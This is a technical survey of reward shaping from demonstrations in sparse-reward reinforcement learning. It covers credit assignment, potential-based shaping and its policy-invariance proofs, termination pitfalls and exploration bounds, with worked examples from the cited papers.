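# Step-by-Step Rewards from a Few Demonstrations in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning

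## Sparse rewards, credit assignment and what a demonstration adds

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. This works best when rewards are frequent, and badly when the only reward comes after the task is finished, as it does for a robot that must fit a peg into a hole or a language model that must reach the right answer to a problem. One remedy is to use a few recordings of someone doing the task to compute an approximate reward for each step. Researchers have tried this in simulated control, robotics and the training of language models. Their methods differ in how they compute rewards from the recordings and in how reliable those rewards are.

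### Basic vocabulary

The program is the learner, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the learner picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. A *policy* is the learner's rule for acting, which assigns each available action a probability in each state. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states, actions and rewards.

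The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. A reward k steps away is usually multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away contributes about 0.37.

Most algorithms rely on predictions of the return. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the learner follows its policy from there. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. With the Q-function of the best policy, a learner could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in every state.

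The *task reward* is the reward that defines the task, here usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It is *sparse* when it is zero on almost every step.

### Finding the reward and knowing what earned it

A sparse task reward creates two problems. The learner must first reach a success, which is the problem of *exploration*, and then work out how much each step contributed to it, which is *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with a task in which the learner must pick up a key and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. Until some run does both, the problem is exploration. Once such runs are in the learner's stored experience, a failure to improve is a failure of credit assignment. Hundreds of idle steps may lie between the key and the door, and the final reward doesn't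 show that picking up the key mattered. Standard algorithms often learn little from a few isolated successes, and they improve when they train on those successes more often. According to the survey, it is an open question how large a share of successes a method needs before it starts to learn.

A lock with ten positions and four possible actions at each illustrates how severe the exploration problem can be. The learner gets no feedback until it has entered all ten actions. A random attempt has a 1 in 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) chance of opening the lock, and a learner that never repeats a code still needs about half a million attempts on average. An attempt with nine correct positions earns the same 0 as an attempt with none, so the learner can only rule out the code it just tried.

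If the lock instead marks each position right or wrong immediately, the learner can try the first action at every position, then the second, then the third. Any position not yet marked right must need the fourth action, so the fourth attempt opens the lock. Even if a wrong action ended the attempt, forcing the learner to solve the positions in order, it would need at most 31 attempts, with three failures for each of the ten positions and one successful run.

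Locks of this kind are a standard example in reinforcement learning theory. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a chain of H states in which the good action moves the learner forward, the bad one leads to a dead end, and only the last state gives a reward. A learner that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess all H actions at once, and its losses grow exponentially with H. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested a noisier lock that flipped the effect of each action with probability 0.1. On longer versions, PPO, a widely used algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions with better-than-expected returns, never collected a reward. PPO with a general-purpose bonus for unfamiliar observations did eventually succeed without demonstrations, but it needed a large number of episodes.

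Frequent rewards do not always help. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward makes a sparse reward dense but leaves the task exactly as hard. They argue that the difficulty depends on how much information an action carries about the return, given the state and the learner's initial policy. For a random learner at any position of the ten-position lock, this is about two millionths of a bit, whereas an immediate right-or-wrong mark carries about 0.8 bits.

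An environment can also provide useful information outside the reward. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a three-digit lock that gives feedback on every digit but a reward only when it opens. A language model can use that feedback to reason about its next guess. A learner that improves only by following its rewards gets far less from the feedback, and step rewards matter most for this kind of learner.

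### How a late reward travels back

*Temporal-difference learning* revises each estimate using the estimate that comes after it. In its best-known form, Q-learning, a step from state s to state s′ with reward r produces the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose all estimates start at zero and only the final step pays. The first success then changes the estimate for the final step and no other, because every earlier step leads to a state whose estimate is still zero. If the updates run in the order of events, the second success reaches the step before it. On the ten-position lock, the learner would have to open the lock ten times before its estimate for the first position moved at all.

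Part of this delay comes from the order of the updates. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) gives an example with four states in a row and a single stored episode of five moves, of which only the last earns a reward. A learner that updates backwards from the end of the episode has the best policy after 5 updates, while one that samples moves from it at random needs more than 40 to have the best policy with near certainty. In the paper's mazes with the densest walls, the backward learner's median path after 100,000 steps was 2.3 times the length of the shortest route, compared with 16.6 times for the learner that sampled single moves at random.

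The same change still helps recent algorithms. *ReversedQ* (Miskala-Dinç and Prins, 2026) reversed the update order of an existing Q-learning method. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an ideal policy scores 100, the score rose from 21.8 to 43.9 on a chain of 20 states and from 9.5 to 21.6 on a five-step combination lock, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap for the lock. Backward updates spread the value of a success to earlier steps faster, but they don't help the learner reach its first success.

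Learning can be even slower than one step per success. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that when rewards are delayed, the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the length of the delay.

*Monte Carlo* methods wait for the episode to end and use the return that actually followed each action, so a success reaches the first step immediately instead of being relayed back through the steps between. These estimates are noisy because the return also reflects every random event and every later choice. As Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain, a Monte Carlo estimate has to average over all the futures that might follow. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, a learner needs about 20,000 attempts with the action and 20,000 without it to detect the difference at two standard errors.

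Intermediate methods look several steps ahead or spread each correction over the steps just taken. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that most of these methods use closeness in time as a proxy for cause. In the key-and-door task, this gives more credit to the aimless steps just before the door than to picking up the key. An informative reward at the pickup would follow the action almost immediately, so few other events could obscure the connection between them.

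### Copying a demonstration

A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of someone or something doing the task, collected before learning starts. It gives the learner a success, or something close to one, before exploration has found any. A perfect demonstration of the lock contains the whole code, so a learner that copies it opens the lock on the first attempt, which beats even the four attempts possible with immediate marks. Why, then, compute rewards?

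Copying the demonstration is enough if the lock is fixed and the recording is perfect, but it fails when the situation changes. If the code depends on a symbol on the lock's face, a sequence recorded under one symbol is useless under another. Similarly, a recorded arm movement misses a cup that has been moved ten centimetres to the left. Copying also works poorly when the dynamics are random. If each press misfires with probability 0.1, replaying the recording gets through all ten positions only 35% of the time, while a policy that uses the display to correct errors could do much better.

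Demonstrations also contain mistakes. Suppose the recorded code has one wrong position and the learner does not know which. Copying the code will never open the lock, but the recording still reduces the search from 1,048,576 codes to 30, because any of the ten positions could be wrong and each has three alternatives. If the recording instead stops before the last position, only four codes remain. Such cases are the best argument for using a demonstration to guide further learning, because the demonstration is valuable but copying it is not enough.

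The most complete demonstrations record both states and actions, as when a person steers a robot by remote control and the software logs every command. Others record only states, for instance because the demonstrator has a different body from the learner or because nobody logged the commands. Video is less informative still, because the learner must first infer the state from pixels. For language models, a demonstration is usually a written solution, with each line of working treated as a step.

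The meaning of "few" also varies. In simulated and physical control, it generally means between one and several dozen trajectories. Collections of written solutions can contain thousands, which is few only compared with the number of attempts a model generates in training.

*Imitation learning* is more flexible than playback. In its simplest form, the learner trains on recorded pairs of state and action to predict what the demonstrator would do, then acts on its predictions. Its characteristic weakness is drift, in which a small error takes the learner to a state slightly outside the recordings, where its predictions are worse and lead to further errors. Suppose the learner errs with probability 1% at each step and never recovers. Over 100 steps, it spends about 37 off course on average, compared with one for a learner that recovers at once. Over 200 steps, it spends about 114 off course,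 so doubling the length of the task roughly triples the time off course. A fixed set of recordings cannot supply corrections for the states the learner actually reaches, though a demonstrator who stayed available could.

The demonstrator's skill also usually limits how well the learner can perform. Pure imitation gives the learner no reason to prefer a shorter route than the recorded one. Averaging over several demonstrators can smooth out their individual mistakes, but performing much better than they do requires a measure of success other than similarity to the demonstrations, such as the task reward.

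### From demonstration to step reward

The methods that follow keep the task reward and use the demonstration to give feedback on each step. Most add a *shaping reward* at each step, and the learner receives the sum of the two, called the *shaped reward*. Some assign each state a *potential*, a number for how promising it is, and reward the learner for moving to states of higher potential. Potential-based shaping is the exact form of this idea. *Reward redistribution* keeps the total reward the same but moves the final reward back to the steps that seem to have produced it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced it for the learner's own episodes, and later work applies it to demonstrations. A *resemblance reward* is given for behaving like the demonstrator, while a *progress reward* comes from a learned estimate of how close the task is to completion.

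Three questions apply to all of these methods. The first is whether the method helps the learner explore, so that it reaches successes it would otherwise have missed, or only helps it reach the same successes sooner. Experiments often don't separate exploration from credit assignment, since a useful step reward helps with both. A comparison on a task that the learner never solves unaided gives clearer evidence about exploration.

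The second concerns *sample efficiency*, meaning how little interaction with the environment the learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Here a step reward should usually be compared with other uses of the same recordings, such as replay, initialising the policy or restarting attempts part-way through the task, rather than with a learner that has no demonstrations.

The third is *distortion*, in which the shaping reward changes which policy is best or which policy the learner ends up with. The lock with one wrong recorded position shows both forms. Suppose the learner earns 2 for every position that matches the recording and 1 for opening the lock. Copying the faulty code then earns 20 and the code that opens the lock earns 19, so the best policy under the shaped reward never opens it. If each match earns only 0.1, the opening code is better, earning 1.9 against 1.0. But a learner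 that has already settled on the faulty code may still stay there, because 29 of the 30 codes that differ from it in one position earn only 0.9.

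## Proofs about the objective: when added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

The standard example of distortion is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Half of each circle brought the bicycle closer to the goal and earned the bonus, and the other half was not penalised.

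The problem can occur with just two states and a goal. Suppose that moving from A to B gives a bonus of 1, moving back from B to A gives 0, and moving from B to the goal gives the task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, a learner that starts at A and shuttles between A and B forever earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Going straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Under the task reward alone, shuttling would earn 0 and going straight to the goal would earn 0.9. More training would not fix this behavior, because shuttling is the best policy for the reward the learner receives.

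### The 1999 theorem and its converse

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that cannot have this effect. The designer picks any potential Φ(s) for each state and adds the following shaping reward to every step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state of higher potential usually adds reward, and moving back subtracts about as much. The theorem establishes *policy invariance*, meaning that the best policies under the shaped reward are exactly the best policies under the task reward.

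The proof is a cancellation. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first and last appears twice with opposite signs, so these terms cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer has to make that term zero by setting the final state's potential to zero. In either case, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner did. This changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the policies keep the same order.

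The same argument works from any later state and after any first action, which gives

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) − Φ(s).

As Klassen notes, this holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy whose return is 0.05 below the best under the shaped reward is therefore also 0.05 below the best under the task reward.

In the two-state example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0. Moving from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Discounted by one step, the −1 becomes −0.9, so each round trip adds up to 0. Going from A through B to the goal gives 0.9 for the first move and 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0 for the second, a total of 0.9. Both totals are the same as with the task reward alone.

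Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that the potential-based form is necessary. The notes *Inverse RL* explain that if F is not potential-based, there are some dynamics and some task reward for which the shaped reward leads to the wrong policy. The task at hand may not be one of those cases. For example, if the bonus for moving from A to B is c instead of 1, still with no penalty for going back, shuttling earns c/0.19 and finishing earns c + 0.9, so finishing is better whenever c is below about 0.21. A bonus of 0.1 therefore leaves the best policy unchanged here, even though it is not potential-based.

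Showing that it does no harm, however, required full knowledge of the dynamics, which a reinforcement learner normally lacks. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse by proving that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even with certain kinds of partial knowledge about the dynamics. For a completely fixed task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

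### The potential as a starting guess

If shaping leaves the best policy alone, what does it change? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an exact answer for Q-learning with a table of values. Take two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts from some table Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the task reward but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Now give both the same sequence of steps. On a step from s to s′ with task reward r, the shaped learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

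r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other learner's table is higher by Φ(s) in state s and by Φ(s′) in state s′. Its correction is therefore

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Because Φ(s′) is the same for every action, we can move it outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. The tables therefore change by equal amounts at every step and always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that compares actions by the gaps between their Q-values, including the usual mixture of greedy and random choices, will behave identically for both learners. Wiewiora extends the result to other temporal-difference methods.

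In the two-state example, the second learner's table starts at 1 for both actions in B and at 0 for those in A. Its first move from A to B has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the estimate for that move rises before the learner has reached the goal. On the ten-position lock, a potential that rises steeply enough along the code would raise the estimate for the first position after one correct press, whereas ordinary Q-learning needed ten successes.

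A potential can therefore help only with exploration and early learning, and it does not give a better final policy to a learner that would have found the best one anyway. Q-learning reaches the same values from any starting table if it keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably, so the influence of the guess eventually disappears. The theorem also does not guarantee how good the policy will be when training stops. It identifies the best policy under the shaped reward, but a learner with a limited training budget may still be far from it.

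A bad initial estimate takes time to correct. Suppose an estimate starts 1 too high for an action that always ends the episode in failure. With a learning rate of 0.1, each attempt removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the learner needs 44 attempts to bring it below 0.01. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) say that a terrible potential slows convergence and wastes exploration, but that the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora gives a stronger warning about tasks where the learner must reach a goal as quickly as possible. In these tasks, estimates that start below their true values can make the time to the first success exponential in the number of states and actions. If the environment is deterministic, estimates that start too high keep that time polynomial. A badly chosen potential can therefore bring back the exploration problem it was meant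 to solve.

Monte Carlo methods benefit less from a potential. The same cancellation lowers the return from state s by Φ(s), whichever action the learner took there. This can make the returns less noisy, as subtracting a good prediction of them would, but it gives no new information about which action was better.

For a small table, Wiewiora advises building the potential into the starting values instead of using shaping. With continuous states, the learner usually relies on a neural network, whose initial outputs are harder to set, so a shaping reward may still be the more convenient way to supply the potential.

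### Where the episode stops

The cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) at the end of an episode, and in practice this term is often not zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The learner therefore chooses the first state, which has no real reward, whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), as it is for practically every discount factor in use.

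The problem does not arise in a task that formally never ends. A learner that stays in the goal state forever receives γΦ(goal) − Φ(goal) at each step. With γ below 1, the discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ(goal), which cancels the potential the learner gained on arrival. If software resets the environment at the goal, the learner never receives these rewards, and the gain is not cancelled.

In the two-state example, even the bonus that caused the circling fits the formula if Φ(goal) can take any value. Setting Φ(A) and Φ(goal) to −5.26 and Φ(B) to −4.74 makes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) come to 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other two moves. The entire distortion is therefore equivalent to a non-zero potential at the goal.

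Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final step, but that fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. Under the correct rule, a robot whose potential is 0.9 when time runs out receives a shaping reward of −0.9 on its last step. This takes back the reward the learner collected as its potential rose, though it can look odd when the potential is an estimate of progress, which is naturally highest at the goal.

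*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general condition that allows the potential to depend on anything, including the whole history of training. For an episode ending at step N, the best policies stay the same if the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the action taken at step t. The simplest way to satisfy this condition is to use a potential that ignores the current action and is zero at the end of the episode. The condition also holds when both terms depend on the action but the dependence cancels.

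### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

A demonstration often contains advice about actions ("turn left here") that a potential over states cannot express directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore proposed potentials over pairs of state and action in 2003, with the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the learner's next action. The sum still cancels, but the Q-values now shift by −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose the true Q-values of two actions are 1.0 and 0.8, and the designer encourages the better one with a potential of 0.5. After training, the shaped Q-values are 0.5 and 0.8, and a greedy learner picks the worse action. To recover the right choice, the learner must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. An implementation that omits this correction discourages the very action that the designer wanted to encourage.

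Potentials can also change while the learner trains, for instance because a model is still estimating them. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko showed that the guarantee still holds with F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s), where each subscript is the time the learner arrived in that state. The program must use the same potential for a state when the learner leaves it as when the learner arrived. If it recomputes the old state's potential with the latest model, the terms no longer cancel. Shaping with changing potentials is also no longer equivalent to starting with a different value table.

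In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues combined both ideas, hoping to let any bonus be added without changing the best policy. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, takes an arbitrary bonus b(s, a) and learns a potential as if it were a Q-function for the reward −b. Once the potential settles, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −b(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals b(s, a) on average. They stated that the Q-values shift only by the initial potential, so starting it at zero would remove any need for a correction. In a 20 × 20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, towards the goal, a learner that received the bonus directly fell into loops and got worse with training. A learner using the new method learned much faster than one without the bonus.

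The invariance claim was wrong. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the shift at time t is the current potential Φ_t(s, a), and that the initial potential gives the right correction only for the very first state and action. The converse of the 1999 theorem already gave reason to doubt the claim. If the shaping reward ends up equal to an arbitrary bonus on average, the best policy under it is the best policy for task reward plus bonus, which may differ from the best policy for the task reward alone.

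The original experiments had used only good advice, so they could not reveal the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues tested a 2 × 2 grid in which the advice gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, learners using the original method failed to settle on the shortest path, and more random exploration did not help. Adding the current potential back fixed this, but the corrected method then learned more slowly from good advice than a learner with no advice. This happens because good advice steadily lowers the potential, so the value added back is lower than the values that shaped the earlier rewards, and the recommended actions look worse than they should.

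Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates Q from the task reward only and keeps the advice in a separate function Φ, learned from −b as before. It then chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the learner is an ordinary one with a head start. PIES found the best policy despite the bad advice, and with good advice it beat the unaided learner clearly in the 20 × 20 grid and on a pole-balancing task, though only slightly in the 2 × 2 grid. The choice of C is the weak point. In the small grid, the best setting was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice, and someone holding a recording of unknown quality does not know which of these applies. Forbes and colleagues make a related criticism, that PIES secures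 its guarantee by removing the advice for part of the training.

### Scale and offset

A potential can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still not help the learner. The value function of the best policy seems to be the ideal potential. With it, every best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the learner would only have to look one step ahead.

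Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this ideal potential in a 25 × 25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, and shifting the starting value by 0.01 also made its later performance steadier. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the learner has to try them all. If they start too low, the first action tried looks better than the untried ones, even when it is bad.

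Discounting adds a problem when the potential rises gradually. A step that raises the potential by δ earns γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative when δ is less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, a robot that gains 0.005 of progress per step starts receiving negative shaping rewards just before the halfway point. Standing still would earn an even lower reward, so the best policy is unaffected. But if a new learner's estimates all start at zero, the negative rewards push its estimate for moving forward below those for untried actions, so it tries something else.

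One fix is to add a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which shifts the reward by the same amount on every step that doesn't end the episode. Müller and Kudenko derive the constant that cancels the mismatch between the rewards and the starting Q-values. However, final states must keep a potential of zero, so the full constant is subtracted from the reward on the last step. With γ = 0.99, raising the reward by 0.01 on each earlier step means lowering the potential by 1, which adds 1 to the reward for every ending, including failure. Early in training, the learner may therefore seek any ending it can reach. Müller and Kudenko consider the fix less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which final state the learner reaches.

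Potentials should also stay between 0 and 1 if the reward for success is 1 and the Q-values start at zero. If the potential just before the goal were above 1, the shaped reward for the final step would be negative, and the first success would teach the learner to avoid the goal until later updates corrected the estimate.

### Leaving out the discount

A tempting simplification is to pay the plain increase in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 1 this is already the correct form. With γ below 1 it splits into two parts:

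Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is ordinary potential-based shaping. The remaining term adds a reward at every step, proportional to the potential of the state the learner enters, so time spent in promising states is rewarded in itself. In the two-state example with Φ(goal) = 0, shuttling now earns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 0.53 instead of 0. If the learner can also wait in B, doing so forever earns 1, the same as finishing.

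Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, whose robot learner uses a learned estimate of progress as its potential, describe the danger as a "semantic trap". In their appendix, they add up the plain increases over T steps and obtain

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_{T−1})] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T).

They then let T go to infinity, which makes the last term vanish, and conclude that the learner maximises the discounted sum of potentials. They argue that it will therefore move to a state of high progress and stay there without completing the task.

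The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for an episode that ends in success. Such an episode ends at a finite T and keeps the term γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T), which the limit removes only for episodes that go on for ever. Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1, and a learner at 0.9 can either finish on the next step or wait for ever. Waiting leaves the potential unchanged, so it earns 0 on every step, while finishing earns the remaining 0.1 plus the task reward of 1. The learner also has no reason to stop short of the goal if it stays in the completed state after success, because that state has the highest potential and the discounted sum is largest when the learner gets there quickly. The same holds under a fixed time limit, as long as the final state keeps its potential.

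Adding the plain increase in potential can make waiting the best policy when finishing is risky. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise fails, ending the episode at a potential of 0. Under the task reward alone, any chance of success is better than waiting. With the plain increase added, the attempt earns 1.1q − 0.9(1 − q) = 2q − 0.9 on average, so the learner should wait if q is below 45%. Setting the goal's potential to zero makes the correct formula safe, but it makes the problem worse here. The attempt then earns q − 0.9 on average, so the learner should wait unless q is above 90%. If the robot could recover from a failure within a few steps, it would regain most of the lost potential, and the distortion would be much smaller.

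The table compares these cases for γ = 0.99, with the learner at a potential of 0.9. In the last row, the learner receives a cruder bonus at every step, equal to the potential itself. The description of a learner that stagnates to collect rewards fits this bonus much better than it fits the plain increase.

| Shaping reward | Waiting for ever | Certain success on the next step | Chance of success needed to justify an attempt |
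|---|---|---|---|
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), potential 0 at every ending | −0.9 | 0.1 | any |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s), potential 1 at the goal | 0 | 1.1 | above 45% |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s), potential 0 at the goal | 0 | 0.1 | above 90% |
| Φ(s′), potential 1 at the goal | 90 | 2 | none is enough |

In Tan and colleagues' experiment on three real robot tasks, removing the policy-invariant form cut average success from 85.0% to 41.3%, and they observed the learner stopping in states that were good enough. Risky manipulation could produce this, as in the calculation above, but so could ordinary failures of exploration in a short training run, which no result about the best policy covers. Their proof that the discounted form is safe also takes the limit of infinite T, so for episodes that stop, it holds only if the potential is zero at the stop.

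### A bound for any other bonus

Many bonuses have no potential behind them, including most rewards for resembling a demonstrator. (Reward redistribution rests on a separate argument, that each trajectory's total stays the same.) For an arbitrary bonus, a general bound limits the damage. If the bonus changes the reward by at most ε on each step, it changes the return of any policy by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

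In the worst case, the bonus raises the return of a bad policy by ε/(1 − γ) and lowers the return of the best policy by the same amount. The policy that is best under the shaped reward therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in return under the original reward, compared with the best policy.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 2. When success is worth 1 and failure 0, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the bonus is only a hundredth of the task reward. To limit the loss to 0.1, the bonus would have to stay below 0.0005 per step. A bonus that is never negative cannot lower the best policy's return, so the bound halves to 1, but that still allows a total loss. The missing discount adds a bonus of this kind. For a potential between 0 and 1, the leftover (1 − γ)Φ(s′) is at most 0.01 per step when γ = 0.99.

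The bound is often stricter than necessary because it depends only on the size of the bonus. In the two-state example, where γ = 0.9, it guarantees that finishing remains the best policy only for bonuses below 0.045, but the true threshold is about 0.21. Subtracting the potential-based part of the bonus first gives a better bound, since that part is harmless at any size. The bound then depends on how far the bonus is from the nearest potential-based one, so a large bonus can be safe. A bonus that the learner can collect indefinitely may change the best policy even if it is small.

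Recent work often adds rewards without any guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write shaping rewards for small grid worlds and did not require the potential-based form. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", in which the learner accumulates bonuses without completing the task. They note that giving a bonus only once per milestone stops the learner from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which trajectories it prefers. On a task with a key and a locked door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the language model had revised its reward based on short training runs. On a task that required crossing a gap in a field of lava, rewards written in a single attempt lowered average success from 64.4% to 38.2%, though results varied widely between runs.

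## Proofs about learning speed: how much exploration a demonstration can save

Policy invariance means that the added reward does not change which policy is best, but the learner still has to find that policy. This reward may not shorten the search, and a badly chosen potential can lengthen it.

Proofs about learning speed put a ceiling on the length of the search, usually in one of two forms. *Regret* adds up what the learner loses while it learns. If V* is the value of the best policy, s₀ is the starting state and π_t is the policy the learner uses on attempt t, then

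Regret(T) = [V*(s₀) − V^π₁(s₀)] + … + [V*(s₀) − V^π_T(s₀)].

If success is worth 1, a learner that is certain to fail its first 500 attempts and then always succeeds has a regret of 500. *Sample complexity* is the number of attempts the learner needs before it can return, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best. Upper bounds on regret and sample complexity usually cover the worst case and leave out constants, so they are more useful for seeing what the length of the search depends on than for predicting that length.

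### The saving depends on how the learner explores

Suppose any wrong press on the ten-position lock now sends the learner to a visible dead end. A perfect demonstration then saves about a million attempts for a learner that presses at random, but no more than 30 for one that remembers which actions lead to the dead end and always tries a new one.

Many practical algorithms explore more like the random learner. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. If ε is 0.1 and the highest estimate is wrong at every position, the learner makes each correct press with probability 0.025 and opens the lock about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) derive a ceiling for such rules. It depends on how much better the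 alternatives to the current policy are, and on how often random deviations reach the states those alternatives use.

Potential-based shaping changes neither quantity, so in a small state space it doesn't change this upper bound. A good potential can still help because, as Wiewiora showed, it acts as a better starting guess. The bound doesn't reflect this benefit because it must hold even for the worst starting guess.

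### Ruling out actions with an upper bound

To prove a gain, a theorem has to assume something about the quality of the guess. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, start from a systematic explorer named UCBVI. It counts its tries of each action in each state, estimates from the counts where actions lead, and gives each action a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N tries. It then plans as if the bonuses were real, which draws it towards actions it has rarely taken. Gupta and colleagues add a value estimate Ṽ that is right to within a factor β:

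Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s).

The learner uses Ṽ to scale its bonuses and caps its own estimate for each state at βṼ(s). Potential-based shaping uses Ṽ differently.

Suppose a robot at a fork can earn 1 by going left and at most 0.4 by going right. If β is 1.5, the cap on the right-hand branch is at most 0.6. After enough tries, the robot's optimistic estimate for going right falls below 1 and it stops going there. It also stops exploring states it can reach only through that branch. The number of tries grows as (βṼ_max)²/Δ², where Ṽ_max is the highest estimate and Δ is the gap between the cap and the value of the best action. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives about 14 tries. If β is 2.4, the cap can be as high as 0.96, which gives 3,600 tries. If β is 2.5 or more, the estimate may not rule out anything.

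The main term of the resulting regret bound is

H · βṼ_max · √(S′AT),

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, A is the number of actions and S′ is the number of states that remain. Without the estimate, H² takes the place of H · βṼ_max and all S states count. For a ten-step task with a single reward of 1 and β = 1.5, the first factor falls from 100 to 15. Most of that gain comes from knowing that success pays only once, which requires no demonstration. Ruling out half of the states cuts the bound by a further 29%.

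In simulated mazes, the estimate helped much more when the learner started between two corridors, one of them useless, than when it had only one corridor to follow. Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by randomly rescaling the true values, so these tests do not show that a learner could get such an estimate from recordings.

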